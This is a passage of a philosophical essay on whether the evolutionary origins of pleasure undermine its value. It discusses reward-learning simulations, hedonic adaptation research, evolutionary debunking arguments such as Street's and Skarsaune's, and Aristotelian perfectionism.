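When the food stayed in one place for 2,500 steps, the best program that used only comparison collected 2,097 units on average, while the best one that learned from *r* alone collected 1,322. The comparison program had an aspiration of 0.9 and a weight *w₃* of 0.4, so each empty square counted as 0.4 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.36, and it moved on to squares it hadn't tried. The other program counted an empty square as 0 whether or not it had been there before, so it found the food largely by chance.

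The gap widened when the food moved every 1,250 steps over a lifetime of 5,000. A program that learned from *r* alone collected 840 units, one that used comparison collected 2,669, and one that combined comparison with expectation collected 2,846. In a simpler version of this task, a program that learned from *r* alone could value the food square at 100 units, while one with a high aspiration valued it at only 5. When the food disappeared, the first program stayed on the empty square for a long time before its estimate fell far enough for it to leave.

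If subjective reward stands for happiness, as Dubey and colleagues assume for illustration, the most successful programs were often discontented. In one test, the payoffs of ten options drifted constantly. The program that raised its aspiration at every step earned the most, while its subjective reward kept falling. But when ten options were almost equally good, comparison lowered subjective reward without improving the choices. In a large world with little food, comparison led some programs to avoid the food square, because reaching it sent them back to starting squares that they had learned to rate very low.

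These results show that dissatisfaction can be useful, but not that a good learner needs it. When the payoffs of the ten options were stable, a standard algorithm that favours options it knows little about collected more than any of the programs that made comparisons, though it did worse than they did after a sudden change. In other simulations, described in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, Gao and Edelman (2016) found that evolving agents whose well-being suffered from their neighbours' success were less likely to survive, especially when food was scarce. Agents generally did better when good events raised their longer-term happiness more than bad events lowered it. Whether selection would favour envy therefore depends on the environment and on how the rest of the agent works.

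### What people get used to

Psychologists once thought that people adapt to almost everything. The idea of a "hedonic treadmill" dates from 1971, and some later researchers concluded that adaptation was quick, complete and inevitable, as *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* recounts. Many early studies compared different people, such as lottery winners and people with spinal injuries, at a single time, so they couldn't measure how much anyone's happiness had changed.

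The psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues used large surveys in Germany and Britain that questioned the same people before and after major events. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, people who married returned, on average, to their earlier level of satisfaction within a couple of years, which fits the models well. The models don't fit unemployment and severe disability as well. Ed Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, concluded that people had not fully adapted to either even after many years.

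In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimate that people regain roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the well-being they first lose to a disability, depending on its severity. If a disability at first lowered someone's well-being by 10 points, 5 to 7 of those points would remain lost. They call their calculations illustrative, but the estimate is far from full recovery.

Unemployment can lower life satisfaction even after people find work again. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 people from Saxony who were 23 in 1996, when East Germany's economy was still in upheaval. In all 16 surveys, those who had never been unemployed were more satisfied than those who had been unemployed once, and those who had been unemployed repeatedly were the least satisfied. By 2016 only 2 per cent were out of work, but the differences remained. Less satisfied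 people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which could explain part of the gap. But *Job displacement and subjective well-being* reviews studies that track the same German workers over time, and these find that unemployment itself lowers life satisfaction.

This evidence poses a problem for Rayo and Becker's model, in which a forager gets over a lasting loss as fully as she gets used to a lasting gain. One reply is that most of these surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives, while the model concerns how they feel. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites research finding that feelings recover faster than life satisfaction after the death of a spouse or child. But *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* cites a study that found life satisfaction more resilient than feelings, so this reply is uncertain.

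Another possible reply is that some misfortunes keep producing bad news. A person looking for work may receive a new rejection every week, and a disability may bring new pain or new obstacles. Under the model, each of these can hurt anew, but the model less easily explains the findings about the Saxons who had been back in work for years.

Adaptation may instead serve to stop people wasting effort on things they can't change. Rayo and Becker (2004) credit this suggestion to Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, an earlier draft of their paper. It could explain why unemployment goes on hurting, since people can end it by finding a job. But it would also lead us to expect nearly full adaptation to permanent disability, which the data don't show.

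### What the models assume

Rayo and Becker show that a moving reference point would be best under certain conditions, but they don't show that human happiness evolved that way. They assume that selection had time to find the best design in a stable ancestral environment, and that one number can summarise a person's emotions. People do adapt and compare, as the model predicts, but several other theories predict this too.

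They also assume that the forager's happiness guides her choice. The experiments on rats and mice cast doubt on this, since changes in dopamine altered how hard animals pursued sugar without altering their "liking" for it. A forager whose "wanting" adjusted to her circumstances could choose the right route even if every harvest gave her the same intense pleasure. The model gives a good reason for the brain to use a relative signal in making choices, but showing that pleasure has to be that signal takes a further argument. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations also blur the distinction between "liking" and "wanting".

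The model also doesn't determine how good or bad each level of happiness feels. The forager would choose the same routes whether 0 was misery and 1 was mild cheerfulness, or 0 was contentment and 1 was ecstasy. So the model can explain why happiness returns to its average, but not why the average is where it is, and it doesn't rule out proposals to raise everyone's baseline.

### Meaning as a reward for helping the group

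In a rival account, only part of well-being fades. Larsen and Witoszek (2024), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on Enhancing Quality of Life*, divide well-being into happiness, which rewards people for solving problems that affect their own survival and reproduction, and meaning, which rewards them for contributing to their community. They base this on multilevel selection, the theory that natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals. Selfish people may do better than generous people in the same group, but cooperative groups tend to outcompete selfish ones, so a feeling that rewards people for helping could have spread despite the disadvantage to the helper.

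Larsen, Witoszek and Yeung (2023), in *A multilevel selection model for prosocial well-being*, explain happiness much as Rayo and Becker do. They argue that happiness is brief because a feeling that never subsided couldn't register the next change, and that meaning lasts because it reflects and strengthens a person's sense of belonging. The two accounts differ over friendship and helping. Rayo and Becker count the welfare of friends as one more kind of output, so the satisfaction of helping a friend should fade like the satisfaction of a good harvest.

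Larsen and colleagues rely mainly on interviews with 32 people who were helping Ukrainian refugees in Norway. Many said the work had given them purpose, and one Ukrainian woman said she felt "bigger on the inside". But the researchers interviewed only committed volunteers, in the first year of the war, so the interviews can't show that a sense of meaning outlasts happiness, or that selection between groups produced that sense. Larsen and Witoszek themselves say that helpers often gain in reputation, and that belonging to a group improves a person's chances of survival and reproduction, so ordinary selection between individuals might have been enough to produce it.

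The distinction between happiness and meaning is still useful because it suggests why unemployment hurts for so long. Someone who loses her job loses both income and a role in which other people relied on her. She may get used to living on less, but if the satisfaction of being useful doesn't fade, the pain of losing it may not fade either. Testing this would require measuring the two losses separately.

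Even if Larsen and Witoszek are right, the sense of meaning did not evolve for the good of the person who feels it. They observe that it can lead soldiers and suicide bombers to die for a cause, and they attribute this to such feelings making people put the group first. This kind of reward can be most intense when a person sacrifices everything.

Step 2 remains plausible, since nothing here casts doubt on the claim that an evolved reward system makes the peach pleasant. But natural selection favoured pleasure because of what it led our ancestors to do, and pleasure could do that without making them lastingly happy. Someone who always does what her reward system prompts her to do may get much of what she pursues and be no happier for long. Biology alone can't settle whether these origins also discredit happiness as a measure of how well her life is going.

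## Does explaining pleasure by evolution undermine its value?

The evolutionary history of sweetness may give us a reason to doubt step 1 of the peach argument, that the pleasant experience is good for the eater, though it gives us no reason to doubt that a ripe peach is pleasant. A sceptic can say that people believe step 1 because ancestors who were drawn to pleasure left more descendants, and that those ancestors would have left just as many if the belief had been false.

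Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* states the general worry by comparing our values with our eyes and ears, which evolution also shaped. Selection tends to favour accurate eyesight, because a forager who mistakes a wasps' nest for a peach will suffer for it. It is harder to see why selection would favour accurate values. If the forager climbs a tree for fruit because she feels that sweetness is worth having, the fruit feeds her whether or not she is right about sweetness.

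### What the argument needs

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, finds the same form in many arguments of this kind. Applied to pleasure, it runs:

1. We believe that pleasure is good because natural selection disposed us to believe it.
2. Natural selection does not track the truth about what is good.
3. So we are not justified in believing that pleasure is good.

An evolutionary argument against the value of pleasure may seem to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of examining the reasons for it. Kahane's example is a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, that would not count against them, because Marx gave reasons that we can assess. But a belief's origin sometimes matters. Someone who discovers that she formed a belief by tossing a coin should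 give it up unless she can find other support.

So the debunking argument avoids the fallacy only where a belief has no other support. The belief that pleasure is good looks vulnerable to the argument because it doesn't seem to rest on any deeper principle. Kahane says much the same about the belief that pain is bad in itself. He also stresses that a successful debunking argument shows only that we lack justification for a belief. Pleasure might still be good, and showing that it is worthless would require a separate argument.

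The causal premise is a large empirical claim. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* objects that a purely scientific explanation of our values may be incomplete, since we may hold some of them partly because we recognise good reasons for them, as we do with mathematical beliefs. This is a fair objection to debunking a worked-out theory of justice, but it is weaker for pleasure, because animals sought pleasant things long before any of them could weigh reasons. Showing that this disposition spread by chance rather than because it was useful would not answer the debunking argument either, since, as Kahane points out, a random process would be even less likely to lead us to the truth.

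The premise that selection doesn't track value implicitly assumes objectivism, Kahane's term for the view that some truths about value hold whatever our attitudes are. If what is good for people instead depends on what they care about, there is no independent truth about value for selection to track.

People often apply these arguments to only one value. Kahane mentions the philosopher Roger Crisp's suggestion that we value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that did so were more successful. A hedonist might welcome this, since it removes a rival to pleasure. But selection explains our attachment to pleasure at least as well, so the same argument would count against hedonism too. Kahane doubts that anyone can limit the argument to the values they want to reject, and thinks it may lead to scepticism about all values.

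### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs this threat at objectivism, which she calls realism. She begins by claiming that selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, people almost always treat the fact that something would help their child as a reason to do it rather than a reason not to. She describes the influence as indirect, because selection gave animals unreflective tendencies to feel that some responses were called for, and human judgements grew out of these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill other men's children, and our considered moral views would have been different too.

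A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. The realist may answer that people can correct their values through reflection. Street replies that reflection always tests some value judgements against others, and that selection has influenced our value judgements as a whole.

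The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is better. The judgement that we should return favours helped our ancestors because it made them return favours, much as snapping shut helps a Venus flytrap to catch insects. We can explain why the judgement spread without assuming that it was true.

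In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune proposes how our beliefs about what is good could be true even if our ancestors grasped no truths about value. Selection made nourishing food, sex and the welfare of one's children pleasant, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for the person who has it, then selection made these things good by making them pleasant, and the same pleasure led people to think them good. The match between belief and truth is therefore not a coincidence.

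This reply assumes that pleasure is usually good, which is the belief in question. Skarsaune acknowledges this and argues that his case holds whether or not the assumption is true. If pleasure is not usually good or pain not usually bad, we are wrong about a great deal, including whether a headache is a reason to take an aspirin and whether army cooks should try to make the food tasty. Realists would then be right to conclude that many of our values are mistaken. Skarsaune has a good answer to Street's charge that realists can't explain why our beliefs would match the truth. But someone who wants to know whether the peach does the eater any good still needs a reason to believe that pleasure is usually good.

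### Knowing pleasure from the inside

The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, and separately Neil Sinhababu, offer such a reason. They argue that we know pleasure is good from feeling it, without relying on an evolved opinion about it. A parent who believes that she owes more to her own children than to strangers can test that belief only against other beliefs. The woman eating the peach seems to have better evidence, because she feels the pleasure itself. If its goodness is part of what it is like to feel it, then she believes the pleasure is good because she feels it, even though selection explains why she enjoys peaches. The causal premise would then be false.

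One objection is that selection may also have shaped how the experience seems to her. By attending to it, she can tell that it is sweet and absorbing and that she wants it to continue. It is less clear that she can observe that it is good in the realist's sense. Creatures that found pleasant feelings worth having would have pursued them harder than indifferent creatures, so the experience would probably seem good to her whether or not it was. Street makes a similar point about pain, noting that a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants.

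A defender of pleasure's value can answer that a feeling that was in no way welcome would not be pleasure. Natural selection could determine whether sugar or chalk produces pleasure, but it couldn't have produced creatures that felt pleasure and found nothing welcome in it. This seems right, but it shows only that pleasure is welcome to the person who has it. Concluding that pleasure is good requires another premise, which the experience doesn't obviously supply.

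People also make mistakes when they introspect about simpler things. The cocaine users described earlier misjudged what they wanted, and if people can misjudge that, they may well misjudge whether a feeling has objective value.

A different objection is that pleasure is merely a feeling we happen to favour. Street approaches this by considering pain. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report the same sensation as before but say it no longer bothers them. This suggests that pain has two elements, a sensation and a reaction against it. She asks whether a sensation must provoke that reaction to count as pain.

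If the realist says no, then a patient with a broken leg could take a miracle drug and come to enjoy his pain. It is hard to believe that the sensation would still give him a reason to stop it, though he would have other reasons to let the leg heal. If the realist says yes, the badness of pain depends on the patient's attitude to it, which the realist meant to deny. Street thinks a parallel argument works for pleasure. On that view, when the eater attends to her pleasure, she finds only that she is in favour of the taste.

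Skarsaune replies that Street conflates four different states: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to stop it, judging that there is reason to stop it, and judging it bad. Animals without concepts can feel pain, so pain can't require either judgement. It may well require the dislike, but realists such as Parfit never said that value was independent of likes and dislikes. Skarsaune takes realism to mean that value is independent of our *beliefs* about it, so that a man in agony who sincerely judges that his agony isn't bad is usually mistaken.

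The research on reward gives Skarsaune some support. The rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still licked their lips at sugar. If they felt anything when they did, they felt pleasure without being motivated to pursue it, and a definition of pleasure in terms of motivation would exclude what they felt.

Street could give up that part of her definition and count liking itself as an evaluative attitude. Much of the remaining disagreement would then be about what to call realism. Both philosophers could accept that the peach is good for the eater partly because she likes the experience, regardless of her theories about value. They would still disagree about why the liking matters. Skarsaune thinks enjoyable experiences are usually good for the people who have them, whatever else those people think, while Street thinks this depends on the rest of their attitudes.

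### If value comes from valuing

Street instead defends antirealism, the view that truths about value depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things. "Before life began, nothing was valuable", she writes. Then creatures appeared that valued some things over others, and those that valued food and safety tended to survive. On her view, things became valuable because creatures valued them, so we should expect to value mostly what helped our ancestors. The debunking argument doesn't threaten this view, because it holds that there are no truths about value independent of our attitudes that selection could have led us away from.

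People can still be wrong about what is good. In one version of the view, which Street describes but doesn't defend at length, someone has a reason to do something if she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, that is, after testing all her value judgements against each other and the facts. A man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if that judgement would not survive the test.

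Most people would still value the pleasure of eating a ripe peach after learning that enjoying ripe fruit once helped foragers get through lean years, because that history doesn't conflict with anything else they care about. So on Street's view, step 1 holds for nearly everyone.

But the peach is good for the eater only because of her attitudes. Street imagines that we might have evolved like social insects and cared about our own survival only so far as it served the community. If such people also gave their own enjoyment no weight, even on reflection, they would lose nothing by never tasting a peach. Likewise, on the version just described, a man who doesn't care, even after full reflection, about the toothache he will have next year has no reason to see a dentist today, although he will hate the pain when it comes. Many people will think he is making a mistake, and a realist about pain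 can explain what the mistake is.

Value that depends on our attitudes isn't optional, since people can't stop liking sweetness just by deciding to. Street says that value depends on the attitudes we have "however we originally came to have them", so attitudes of any origin can count.

### Should economists distrust happiness?

Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, argue that happiness is an incentive system that spread because it led people to reproduce, and that welfare economists' calculations are therefore a poor measure of how well a society is doing. Welfare economists assess a policy by how far it satisfies people's own preferences, and they put a money value on that satisfaction. Burnham and Phelan suppose that the banker J. P. Morgan would have paid a thousand dollars for a cigar that cost him one dollar. Economists would credit him with 999 dollars of "consumer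 surplus" and add it to the cigar maker's profit.

If the origin of happiness were their only evidence against its value, their argument would commit the genetic fallacy. A feeling can be good to have even if it spread because it helped copy genes. They warn against judging whether something is good by its history, noting that medicines are artificial and smallpox is natural. By the same rule, the history of happiness can't count against its value.

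Most of their case, however, concerns how evolved preferences work today. Pleasures fade, as Rayo and Becker's model predicts, and people overestimate how long a new car will please them. Tastes that served foragers well now lead people to drugs and junk food. People sometimes pay to harm their rivals, and they give too little weight to the distant future. Researchers can check all of this without assuming anything about evolution, and it would be as much of a problem for welfare economics if a benevolent designer had made our brains. Evolution helps explain why our preferences mislead us and suggests where else they might, which is a legitimate use of a belief's origins.

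These faults are good evidence that what people will pay is a poor measure of how well they live, but weaker evidence that happiness is a poor measure. Burnham and Phelan think that addicts would be better off if the world forgot how to make fentanyl, even though no other substance gives them as much happiness. A hedonist can agree, because she counts the pleasure and pain of a whole life, including withdrawal and the years lost to an overdose. Burnham and Phelan also treat dopamine release as the cause of happiness, which the experiments on "liking" contradict. Some addicts may pay a lot for a dose that they "want" intensely but hardly enjoy. That is another reason not to measure how well they live by what they spend, but it gives us no reason to think that enjoyment doesn't matter.

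Burnham and Phelan's discussion of pain has a similar gap. They describe Gabby Gingras, who was born unable to feel pain and as a small child scratched her cornea and cracked most of her teeth. They conclude that pain is not necessarily bad. Her case shows that pain is useful, but hedonists can accept that and still hold that pain is bad in itself. In their view, pain can be worth having because it prevents injuries, just as an unpleasant medicine can be worth taking.

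At one point Burnham and Phelan even rely on the measure they reject. Welfare economists would call it an improvement to give half a country extra food and cars while taking nothing from the other half. Burnham and Phelan answer that the other half would probably suffer from the comparison. This is a fair criticism on the economists' own terms, but it treats people's unhappiness as a real harm.

They admit that they have nothing to replace welfare economics with. This is a bigger problem than they acknowledge, because they still judge some things to be good, such as a world without fentanyl, which they think would be better. They make those judgements with brains that have the same evolutionary history as the brains of people who enjoy cigars. If that history discredited happiness, it would discredit their judgements too.

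### Accepting the origins and keeping the values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, accepts much the same biology but responds quite differently. He asks why selection, which favours only reproductive success, didn't produce people who care about nothing else. He answers that no early brain could have worked out that eating sugar in the autumn would help it survive the winter and mate in the spring. Selection could much more easily produce an animal that liked the taste of apples and learned how to get more of them. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed.

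As Pinker also argues, people go on seeking what they enjoy whether or not it leaves them more descendants. Yudkowsky describes the single goal of reproduction as having splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". He is glad that it did, and admits that he is a human saying so. He finds a life devoted to reproduction dull because of his tastes for novelty and challenge. He answers "So what?" to the point that these tastes came from the same process as the taste for sugar.

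This doesn't answer the realist's worry, because it gives no reason to think our tastes match an independent truth. But if Street is right that value comes from valuing, we don't need such a reason, and Yudkowsky is entitled to judge by the standards he has.

We also can't use his answer to decide which desires to keep. Pleasure in a rival's failure may be as much a product of selection as the love of music. To choose between them, we have to ask how each fits with the other things we care about, and knowing their history can help. Someone who learns that her craving for sugar evolved in a time of scarcity has a reason to stop treating it as a guide to what her body needs, though this gives her no reason to stop enjoying peaches.

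### What evolution can show about steps 1 and 3

An evolutionary explanation removes one argument for step 1, the claim that the experience of eating the peach is good for the eater. Kahane quotes Parfit's point that if we would all have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is justified. So the near-universal opinion that pleasure is good is weak evidence by itself. The better support for step 1 is that anyone who feels pleasure welcomes it, and that if pleasure were worthless, a vast number of our ordinary judgements about what to do would be wrong.

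This falls short of proof, but a sceptic who rejects it may have to reject other things too. Kahane considers the reply that the same argument would also undermine our standards for good reasoning, which the sceptic needs to make her case.

Step 3 says that human nature is part of what makes the experience good, but the evolutionary explanation supports only causal grounding. In Skarsaune's account, selection made the peach pleasant but didn't make pleasure good. In Street's, the eater's attitudes make the peach good for her, whether they came from her ancestors, her upbringing or a brain implant. Both accounts can therefore allow that someone whose implant makes chalk delicious has as good an experience as the peach-eater, provided that she is as happy with it on reflection.

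The evolutionary explanation doesn't refute step 3 either. Burnham and Phelan observe that supermarket shoppers trust food labelled "all natural", and the same habit may lead some people to believe that what fits our nature is good for us. But perfectionists give reasons for thinking that human nature sets a standard for a good life, and we have to judge those reasons directly, as with Marx on alienation.

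## Can human nature be the standard of a good life?

Step 3 of the peach argument needs a reason to think that human nature does more than cause our enjoyment, and is part of what makes things good for us. The best-known attempt to supply one is Aristotle's function argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on human nature gives it in roughly this form:

1. If the characteristic function of a kind of thing is to do something, then a good thing of that kind does it well.
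2. The characteristic function of human beings is to exercise reason, or to live according to it.
3. So a good human being is one whose life centrally involves exercising reason, or living according to it.

Aristotle supports the first premise with examples of bodily organs and social roles, such as eyes and flute-players. The function of an eye is to see, so a good eye is one that sees well. These examples are persuasive because we already know what eyes and flute-players are for. But a human being isn't an organ of anything larger, and being human isn't a job, so the second premise needs separate support. Aristotle could provide it because he thought every living thing develops towards a mature form, which is its end, as an acorn develops into an oak.

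Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is about being a good human being, while step 3 is about what is good *for* a human being. A worker honeybee that stings a bear does what worker bees characteristically do, and dies of it. Likewise, a doctor may act as a good human being would by nursing the sick, and die as a result. Aristotle made the further claim that living well as a human being is also the best life for the person living it.

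### Judging a cat as a cat

The philosopher Michael Thompson has revived Aristotle's idea by looking at how people describe living things. "The domestic cat has four legs" doesn't mean that every cat has four legs, and a cat that loses one under a car doesn't make it false. Such statements can be true even when they fit only a small minority. Acorns grow into oaks, although most of them rot or end up inside a squirrel. Thompson calls these statements "Aristotelian categoricals". Together with a fact about one animal, they support a judgement about it:

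- The domestic cat has four legs.
- Tibbles has three.
- So Tibbles is, in that respect, defective.

The standard comes from the kind of thing Tibbles is, whatever anyone wants from him. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot applies this pattern to human character. A lioness that doesn't teach her cubs to hunt is defective as a lioness, and Foot thinks that an unjust person is defective as a human being in the same sense of the word. She allows for one large difference, that humans act for reasons. Being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, she writes, but choosing not to have them need not be, since someone's work may give her reason to give up family life.

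Only some true statements about cats set a standard for them, and Rosalind Hursthouse identifies which by naming the ends that a creature's traits should serve. In plants these are survival and the continuance of the species. Social animals have two more: characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. Reason changes how humans pursue all four. People flourish when they do what they correctly see reason to do, as long as they still serve the four ends. This condition probably rules out impartial care for everyone as a virtue, presumably because it would lead people to neglect their own children and friends. But the encyclopedia entry questions whether the four ends settle what a good life contains, since Hursthouse first requires people to act on good reasons.

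Hursthouse's third end gives step 3 a definite meaning. Enjoying ripe fruit is characteristic of human beings and enjoying chalk isn't, so only the peach-eater is having a human pleasure. Hursthouse doesn't explain why this should matter to the chalk-licker, who feels just as good.

Thomas Hurka's perfectionism relies on essential properties instead of a description of how humans live. On his view, the best life develops to a high degree the properties that make us human. These are the properties that no human could lack and that only a living thing could have. The second condition excludes being made of atoms, for example, which we share with stones. Hurka doesn't use uniqueness to humans as the test, because it would let in odd properties such as hair on both eyelids and fleshy buttocks, which Aristotle listed as distinguishing marks of humans. Hurka argues that the properties that pass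 his test are a functioning body and the capacities for theoretical and practical reason, so understanding a theorem or carrying out a difficult plan makes a life better.

Hurka's theory has the same gap as Aristotle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism observes that if the goal is to develop human nature, it is puzzling why each person's own development should have special value for her.

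### A species with no finished form

*Recent Work on Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer 2014) explains that an organism belongs to its species because of its ancestry. Gold is different, since any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. A creature on another planet that resembled us in every detail would not be human, while a child of human parents who never acquires language is as human as anyone. There is also no hidden property shared by all humans and only humans, since not even a single gene occurs in all members of a species and nowhere else. This is a problem for Hurka because some humans never have the capacity for reason, so if the word "human" names a biological species, reason is not essential to being human.

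The Darwinian objection also threatens Aristotle's second premise, which depends on there being such a thing as a fully developed human. On the older view, as the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober describes it, every organism tends towards a natural state unless something interferes. In Darwin's theory, differences between individuals are what allow species to evolve by selection, rather than signs of interference. For example, some adults can digest milk and others can't, and nothing in evolutionary theory makes either group more fully developed.

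Biologists and psychologists can still speak of human nature in other senses. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, for example, argues that people's ability to pursue shared goals explains much about their language and culture. Kronfeldner and colleagues think scientists may need several such concepts, some to describe what humans are typically like and others to explain it. But none of these concepts establishes how a person ought to be. A defender of step 3 needs a concept of human nature that is compatible with evolutionary biology and can also serve as a standard. The encyclopedia entry on human nature discusses three proposals.

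### Three replies to Darwin

Hursthouse and Alasdair MacIntyre point out that evolutionary biology isn't the only science of living things. Physiologists distinguish healthy kidneys from failing ones, and people who study animal behaviour can tell when a mother monkey is treating her infant abnormally. Hursthouse says that in ethics we are interested in humans as they are now, have been for a few thousand years, and will be for perhaps not much longer than that. "The human species" in her theory therefore isn't quite the species that evolutionary biologists study, and the standard may shift if people change, but both consequences seem acceptable.

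The more serious problem is that judging a trait normal isn't the same as judging it beneficial. A neutered cat can't reproduce, as cats characteristically do, but she may live longer and more comfortably than other cats. A failing kidney is bad for a patient because it makes her ill and may kill her, and we can say so without mentioning what is normal for the species. We can therefore use physiology to show that a trait is abnormal, but we need another argument to show that the abnormality makes a life worse.

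Thompson replies that we don't get the idea of a human life form from biology. Anyone who thinks of herself as breathing, eating or in pain already thinks of herself as a living thing of some kind. If we need this idea before we can study ourselves, no discovery about evolution can refute it. But the idea tells us very little. Someone can be sure that she has a life form without knowing whether it includes monogamy, justice or a taste for peaches. To find out, she has to look at what people are like, which brings back all the disagreements about which traits count. The encyclopedia entry adds that people also readily attribute inner purposes to races and sexes. The ease with which we make such statements about humans is therefore poor evidence of a real standard behind them.

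Martha Nussbaum treats the question of which capacities are central to a human life as an ethical one, and doesn't try to derive ethics from facts about the species. She answers the question by reflecting on what we could recognise as a fully human life. Her list includes bodily needs as well as play, humour and practical reason, and she uses it to argue about what governments owe to people with disabilities. Critics object that a single norm for the species disrespects groups such as deaf communities, whose members may want to set their own standards for their lives.

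Evolutionary biology can't refute Nussbaum's list, because she didn't base it on evolutionary biology. But then human nature no longer explains what is good for us. If play is on the list because we judge that a life without it would be poor, then we are basing the claim about human nature on a judgement about a good life, whereas step 3 requires the reverse.

Another problem is that step 3 of the peach argument is inferred from step 2, and the inference works only if "human nature" means the same thing in both. Step 2 concerns the reward system that natural selection left us with. Thompson's life form, which we are supposed to know independently of biology, and Nussbaum's list, which we choose by ethical reflection, both differ from the evolved nature in step 2. Of the three replies, Hursthouse's stays closest to that evolved nature.

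### Flourishing as good functioning

Bloomfield, in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, thinks Foot and Thompson gave up on biology too soon. He starts from the idea of a biological function, which already includes a distinction between success and failure. A heart isn't doing what hearts ought to do during a heart attack. Bloomfield argues that the same kind of "ought" applies to parents who neglect their children.

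His theory of flourishing concerns what the whole animal does, such as eating, finding its way, mating and raising young, rather than what its organs do. A member of a species flourishes if and only if it has developed, to a high or excellent degree, the propensities for carrying out the whole-animal functions characteristic of its species. These are the functions that solve the typical problems of its life in the environments where the species normally lives. He thinks courage, temperance, justice and wisdom are the most plausible candidates for the traits that solve these problems in humans.

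Bloomfield's theory allows people without children to flourish, because it treats fitness as a propensity rather than a count of actual descendants. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor may leave more descendants, but the twins were equally fit. Likewise, a healthy oak planted too far from other oaks to reproduce is no less fit, and a woman who chooses not to have children may be as fit as her sister who has four. Sterile animals do have a fitness of zero, but Bloomfield says that even a mule can flourish, because flourishing depends on how well the animal has developed its characteristic functions.

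These results are sensible, but they leave fitness with little role in the theory. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants than the alternatives, which may be far from excellent, so the standard implied by "high or excellent" comes from somewhere else. The definition also requires the propensities of an excellent parent, even in someone who will never be a parent. A woman who would be hopeless with children and has never wanted any falls short on this theory, though it is hard to see what she is missing.

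The definition also doesn't mention pleasure or pain. Bloomfield suggests that a creature doing as well as it can in terrible circumstances may be at the height of its flourishing, and he sets luck aside because we can't control it. Someone who bears a long and painful illness with courage may then be flourishing, so the theory seems to describe excellence rather than well-being.

### Bad traits, trivial traits and a wolf that can reason

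Elijah Millgram accuses theories like Foot's of being Pollyannaish, because natural selection also seems to have left humans with tendencies to kill infants, to rape and to dominate one another in certain circumstances. Anyone who makes human nature the standard of a good life has to explain why these tendencies aren't part of that standard.

Bloomfield accepts that selection probably favoured some traits that can do harm. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy describes how mothers who can't care for a newborn often abandon it, and in the direst circumstances kill it. Bloomfield replies that a trait can help people survive in desperate conditions but harm them in safe ones, where using it counts as a malfunction. For example, anger may have evolved to ward off danger, so a man who shouts at his children after a bad day at work is misusing it.

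This works for the man who shouts, but a mother who abandons her baby in a famine is in the same conditions that favoured the tendency to do so. Bloomfield answers that the act can still be problematic even if the tendency was selected for, and that such mothers probably felt terrible remorse. He leaves moral theory, informed by evidence, to sort the traits that lead to flourishing from those that don't. But if we need a moral theory for that, having a biological function isn't what makes a trait part of a good life.

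Trivial traits pose a different problem for perfectionism. In *Three arguments for perfectionism*, Dale Dorsey (2010) criticizes the theory by examining why it appeals to people. If we really found it plausible that developing human nature is good, then learning that a capacity belonged to human nature should incline us at least slightly to value developing it. But if blinking turned out to be essential to being human, few people would feel any inclination to think that blinking skillfully made a life better. This suggests that perfectionism appeals to us because we already value knowledge and reason, and that calling them human nature adds nothing to their value.

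In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Gwen Bradford (2016) defends the theory against this charge. She argues that it would exclude some embarrassing candidates, such as the capacity to suffer hypothermia, which largely results in death and so would conflict with our other capacities. She also notes that the failure of one account of human nature doesn't refute the general idea. Both points are fair, but neither explains why we don't see harmless traits like blinking as any part of a good life.

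Even if the defender's list contained only attractive traits, someone could still ask why she should live up to it. John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires the power to reason. Wolves hunt in packs, and an ordinary wolf joins in. The rational wolf can see that he might lie in the sun while the others hunt and then take his share of the meat. He can agree that wolves need to cooperate and still ask why he should do what wolves do. Gary Watson similarly wonders why, even if we could say what is characteristic of our species, we should care about living distinctively human lives "rather than living like pigs or gangsters".

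Bloomfield takes Watson's question seriously. He says that if gangsters turned out to have the best lives available to humans, Al Capone should replace Socrates as a moral example, though he is confident this won't happen. By answering this way, he concedes that what matters is which life is best, and that knowing which life is typical of our species doesn't settle this.

If the rational wolf is miserable alone and delighted by a chase in company, he will be better off hunting with the pack, and his nature explains why. But this gives him a reason only because of how each life would go for him. If he were the rare wolf who was just as happy dozing, the fact that wolves hunt in packs would give him no reason to join them. So the best answer to him relies on causal grounding, which we already had in step 2.

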